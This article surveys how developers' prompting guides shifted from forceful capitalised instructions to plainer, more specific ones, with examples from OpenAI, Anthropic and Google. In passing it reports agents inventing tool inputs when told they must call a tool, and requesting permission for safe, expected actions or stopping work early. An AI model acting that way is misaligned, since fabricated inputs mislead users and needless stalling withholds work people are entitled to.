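Unneeded reminders can do harm. Of the 1,841 messages about unproductive strategies, a model acting as judge found 700 unjustified. In one pilot task, an agent without reminders found that pytest was missing and later installed it. With reminders, it first tried to write alternative code and installed pytest only after more failures.

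CCTU's feedback was more exact, because its harness identified the rule the agent had just broken and prompted it to make a correction. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations, while every other model corrected less than 60%, with OpenAI's o3 at 19%. Some violations could not be corrected, because exceeding the limit on exchanges ended the task. But agents also left many correctable mistakes unfixed, such as a missing element in the final answer.

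## How developers' prompting advice changed with newer models

Most people who instruct agents follow prompting guides, often from the companies that make the models, rather than run experiments on their wording. Over about two years, the guides' usual advice on emphasis largely reversed.

*Prompt Design and Engineering* (Amatriain, 2024) still recommended forceful wording without reservation. In a short section called "Being forceful", Amatriain claims that "all caps and exclamation marks work!" His evidence is one example from ChatGPT, with no measurements.

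A year later, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* described capitals, bribes and tips as generally unnecessary. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally than earlier models, and warned that it might give too much weight to emphasis left over from older prompts. OpenAI also warned that a model told "you must call a tool before responding to the user" may invent the tool's inputs or leave them empty when it lacks the information for the call. Its remedy keeps the "must" but tells the model to ask the user for the missing information instead.

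OpenAI didn't fully follow its own advice. In its best-performing prompt for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, it wrote "NEVER end your turn without having solved the problem" and called insufficient testing the "NUMBER ONE failure mode". OpenAI also reports that its score on this benchmark rose by "close to 20%" when it added three reminders telling the model to keep going until it had solved the problem, to read files instead of guessing, and to plan before each tool call. Two of the reminders contained capitals, but all three also added instructions, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of emphasis. The size of the gain is also unclear, because "20%" could mean percentage points or a relative increase. If the final score was the 55% that OpenAI reports, the score without the reminders was about 35% under the first reading and about 46% under the second.

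### When emphasis began to backfire

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes a prompt from the coding tool Cursor that said "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" and told the model to get the "FULL picture" before replying. This had helped older models, which needed encouragement to gather information. GPT-5 already did so by default, and on small tasks the prompt often made it search repeatedly for things it knew. Cursor softened the wording and saw less unnecessary tool use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* gives this as a general tip, "Avoid overly firm language".

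The revision changed the prompt's instructions as well as softening their wording. Under the new prompt, the model should gather more information if it has made an edit that may only partly meet the request and isn't confident about it. The printed part of the old prompt set no such condition for searching. The old prompt also suggested asking clarifying questions, while the new one discourages asking the user for anything the model can find itself. Cursor's experience is decent evidence that the old prompt suited GPT-5 badly, but it doesn't show that the capital letters were the cause.

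Anthropic gives similar advice. It says Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did, so prompts that once corrected too little tool use may now cause too much. It recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". This example is cleaner because the condition after "when" can stay the same, so almost nothing changes except intensity. Anthropic doesn't publish tool-use rates for either version.

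Signal detection theory offers one explanation for the reversal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models are equally good at judging whether a task needs a tool (d′ = 1.5), but the newer one calls the tool more readily. Suppose also that emphasis in the prompt lowers either model's threshold for calling the tool by one standard deviation.

| | Calls when needed | Calls when not needed |
|---|---|---|
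| **Older model, plain** | 58% | 10% |
| **Older model, forceful** | 88% | 38% |
| **Newer model, plain** | 88% | 38% |
| **Newer model, forceful** | 99% | 76% |

Emphasis adds about 31 points of useful calls and 28 points of unnecessary ones on the older model, but only 10 points of useful calls and 38 points of unnecessary ones on the newer model. The old prompt can therefore become a bad one even if the newer model is no more sensitive to capitals, although Anthropic believes its models did become more sensitive.

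Models' default behavior doesn't always change in the same direction from one version to the next. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 and reasons more. Anthropic recommends that developers who want more searching or file reading describe when and why the model should use the tool. It doesn't suggest returning to capital letters. Opus 4.7 also starts fewer subagents (further agents that each handle part of a task), so Anthropic suggests telling it to start several when working across many files or items, and none for work it can finish in a single response.

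### Naming the action and giving the reason

Much of the advice to be specific is older than the warnings against forceful wording. Anthropic was already telling users of its 2025 Claude 4 models to be explicit and to explain why an instruction matters.

According to Anthropic's current guide, Claude will sometimes only make suggestions when asked "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?", even if the user wanted it to edit the code. Anthropic recommends "Change this function to improve its performance" instead. This names the action without adding emphasis. It also adds a goal, performance, so it may change which edits Claude makes as well as whether it makes them.

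Anthropic shows the value of giving a reason by replacing "NEVER use ellipses" with a longer instruction, which explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and won't be able to pronounce ellipses. The new version still says "never", but in lower case. Anthropic argues that Claude can generalise from the explanation. An agent told that its words will be spoken might also avoid tables and web addresses, which the original rule didn't mention.

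A test that only counted ellipses would miss that benefit and might rate the two versions equally, since the bare rule is easy to follow. A better test would also count other text that sounds wrong when read aloud, and would include a version with the reason but no ban. A reason can also limit when a rule applies. If a user asks for a passage to print on a poster, an agent given the reason could infer that ellipses are probably fine there, but the bare rule would still forbid them. A developer who wants no exceptions may not want the agent to reason this way.

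### Removing most of Claude Code's system prompt

In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* announced that the company had removed over 80% of the system prompt for its coding agent, Claude Code, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". This suggests that even if specific instructions work better than vague ones, adding more of them doesn't always improve a prompt.

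One very exact rule in the old prompt told Claude to write no comments by default, never to write multi-line comment blocks, and to use "one short line max". The new prompt replaces it with an instruction to write code that reads like the surrounding code and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

In a file with almost no comments, both rules lead to roughly the same result. But if every function in a project begins with a five-line description of its inputs and outputs, an agent following the old rule describes a new function in one line or not at all, which is wrong for that project. Under the new rule, it writes about five lines. Anthropic knew the old rule was sometimes wrong, but accepted this because older models wrote bad comments so often without it.

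The new rule is less specific in that it sets no number of comment lines, but it gives the agent a way to find the right number for each project, which "use good judgement" would not. It offers little help in an empty project, and it may lead an agent to copy bad habits. It is also harder to check, because a program can count comment lines but can't easily determine whether a comment fits in. The edit isn't a pure test of specificity, because it also removed the word "never" and turned a ban into a positive instruction.

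Removing rules can also remove conflicts. In transcripts of its own use of Claude Code, Anthropic found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, skills and users had each contributed instructions. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but doing so took effort.

Anthropic discarded less guidance than the 80% figure suggests, because it moved some of it elsewhere. It put detailed instructions for reviewing and verifying code into skills that Claude loads when needed. It deleted repeated instructions about tools from the system prompt and kept them in the tools' descriptions. It also moved away from giving examples of tool use, which it thinks restrict newer models, and relies more on the design of the tools. For instance, an agent can learn a lot about how to use a to-do tool from seeing that a task's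 status can only be "pending", "in_progress" or "completed".

"No measurable loss" is also a weaker claim than "no loss". Anthropic doesn't name the evaluations or report their sizes or scores. If it had tested each prompt on a different set of 500 tasks and about 75% succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 5 points either way, so a loss of 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed. Using the same tasks for both prompts, or using more tasks, would narrow the interval.

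Coding evaluations mainly measure success, so they may miss the effects of style instructions such as the old comment rule. Gloaguen and colleagues found that context files changed which tools agents used but barely affected success. The deleted instructions could similarly have affected Claude's behaviour in ways the scores didn't capture. Even so, the result is good evidence that Claude didn't need most of the text in every session to complete coding tasks.

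### How much detail newer models need

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* also warns that skills written for older models are often "too prescriptive" for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. Anthropic suggests removing old instructions if the model does better without them. It also says a short instruction to be brief works as well as a list of every kind of wordiness to avoid. Its sample instruction is about 90 words long, though, and still names several habits to avoid, including sentence fragments and abbreviations.

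The same guide describes a case where the model needs more instruction. Anthropic recommends a `send_to_user` tool for agents that work alone for a long time, so that they can show the user an exact message before finishing. Fable 5 rarely calls the tool unless the system prompt specifies when to use it, even though the tool's description explains its purpose. Anthropic's sample instruction names the tool, when to use it (between tool calls) and what kind of content to send, and it excludes routine narration so that the agent doesn't overuse the tool. This seems to conflict with the advice to move tool instructions out of the system prompt and into tool descriptions. A plausible explanation is that a coding agent has to read files to get far in a task but can finish without sending an interim message.

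Facts about the user's aims and project also remain useful. Anthropic advises developers to fill CLAUDE.md mostly with surprising features of the codebase, such as a rule that all type definitions belong in one file, and to leave out what Claude could learn by reading the code. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable as the first model with which the quality of the work depends mainly on its author's ability to clarify what the model doesn't know.

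### OpenAI's decision rules and Google's tool references

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to keep "ALWAYS", "NEVER", "must" and "only" for things that should hold in every case, such as safety rules and required output fields. For judgement calls, such as whether to search, it recommends decision rules. Its sample rule for ordinary questions tells the model to start with one broad search and to search again only in listed circumstances, for example when a required date is missing or the user asked for a full list.

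That rule is far more specific than "ALWAYS search before answering". OpenAI criticizes older prompts for specifying too much of the process, as in "First inspect A, then inspect B". Anthropic similarly says that "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a step-by-step plan written by a person. Both companies mainly warn against fixing the order of steps or a value that should vary. They still recommend specifying the condition that should trigger an action and, where it matters, the tool to use.

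OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* gives the most detailed numbers. In a sample of internal coding-agent tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut tokens by 41–66% and costs by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and tells developers to check them on their own tasks. Its advice on leaner prompts covers repeated instructions, examples and wordy tool descriptions, so it's unclear which of these had been doing harm. OpenAI also doesn't say whether scores rose by 10–15 percentage points or by 10–15% of the original score.

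Repetition, a form of intensity, can cause overtriggering. In OpenAI's example, saying "ask first" or "wait for approval" several times can make GPT-5.6 request permission for safe, expected actions. OpenAI recommends stating such a rule once and naming the actions the agent can take freely, such as reading files and running tests. It also recommends specific instructions for a feature that lets the model write a program to call several tools. OpenAI says developers should state which stage of the work the feature is for, which tools the program may call and when to stop, rather than just telling the model to use the feature "efficiently".

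According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to instructions in skills and files such as AGENTS.md, and an unclear or conflicting instruction can make it stop work early. OpenAI suggests telling the model that the user's instructions take precedence over a skill's, and having it quote the instruction that made it pause. The developer then knows which sentence to try removing. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to reconsider even "be concise", because GPT-6.2 already writes more briefly.

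Google Cloud's *Instructions* describes a more formal way to name a tool. Developers can write `{@TOOL: get_weather}` inside an ordinary sentence, and the editor highlights the reference when it recognises the syntax. Choosing the tool from the editor's menu should prevent misspelt names, but Google doesn't claim that the syntax forces the agent to call the tool. Google also recommends writing instructions as steps, each with a trigger and an action. It says agents "may perform better" with this structure, but gives no figures.

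In a sample prompt, Google tells the agent to use the weather tool "ONLY for specific weather requests". The capitals emphasise the word that rules out using the tool for other requests. Tom's Guide quotes Google's advice that Gemini 3 responds best to direct, clear instructions and may over-analyse elaborate prompts written for older models. Google's *Prompt design strategies* also recommends clear, specific instructions.

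Google Cloud, Anthropic and OpenAI all favour direct instructions, but they differ in how much of the procedure to write down. Google Cloud's sample sets out a whole conversation, from the greeting to the farewell, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly describe the result they want and let the model decide how to reach it. Some of this difference probably reflects the products. A company may want its weather or customer-service agent to handle every conversation in much the same way, but a coding agent can't fix every bug with the same sequence of steps.

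Developers also disagree somewhat about examples. Google Cloud warns that too many can make an agent follow them rigidly, and OpenAI advises keeping those that express a product requirement or correct a measured problem. Anthropic still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control the format and tone of Claude's output in its general guide, though its Claude Code team now avoids them for tool use.

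### How far to trust the guides

Developers' advice deserves some weight because they see how large numbers of people use their models and can run tests that outsiders can't. But they publish few of those tests, and none of the figures in these guides comes from a comparison of calm and forceful wordings of the same instruction. The companies also have an interest in presenting each new model as needing less help.

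Independent evidence on overtriggering is limited and mixed. In the study by Sun and colleagues, an instruction requiring tool use increased calls on some tasks and reduced them on others. In Codeminer42's trial, the most forceful instructions didn't make Claude Opus 4.6 load a skill on every turn, but the trial wasn't designed to count unnecessary calls.

The advice is also specific to each model, and some of it has changed direction within a few months.

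| Model | Behaviour its developer describes | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Follows instructions literally | Remind it to persist, use tools and plan |
| GPT-5 | Gathers context thoroughly by default | Soften demands for thoroughness |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Respond more to the system prompt | Remove "CRITICAL" and "MUST" from tool instructions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Calls tools less often | Say when and why to use a tool |
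| GPT-6 Astra | Asks more questions and may delegate too little | Say when to proceed alone and how much to delegate |

Anthropic tells developers to treat any technique that names a model as measured on that model, and to test it again before using it on another. For example, it publishes different versions of its instruction on children's medicine doses for different models and asks developers to copy the right one exactly. Its general samples still include "you MUST read the file before answering" and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points", which are less consistent with its advice on tone. These may be leftovers, or they may mark rules that Anthropic considers absolute, as OpenAI's distinction would allow.

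Developers can test their own prompts with the method OpenAI recommends for GPT-5.6. They start with a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerun the same evaluations. This shows which parts still matter on the current model, provided the evaluations measure the behaviour each instruction was meant to produce.

To test Anthropic's claim about emphasis, an experimenter would give an older and a newer Claude model both versions of the tool instruction, on tasks that need the tool and tasks that don't, and check whether the forceful version adds more unnecessary calls on the newer model than on the older one. In the invented example above, the forceful version adds 38 points on the newer model and 28 on the older one. Detecting that 10-point gap 80% of the time would take about 600 tasks that don't need the tool for each combination of model and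 wording.
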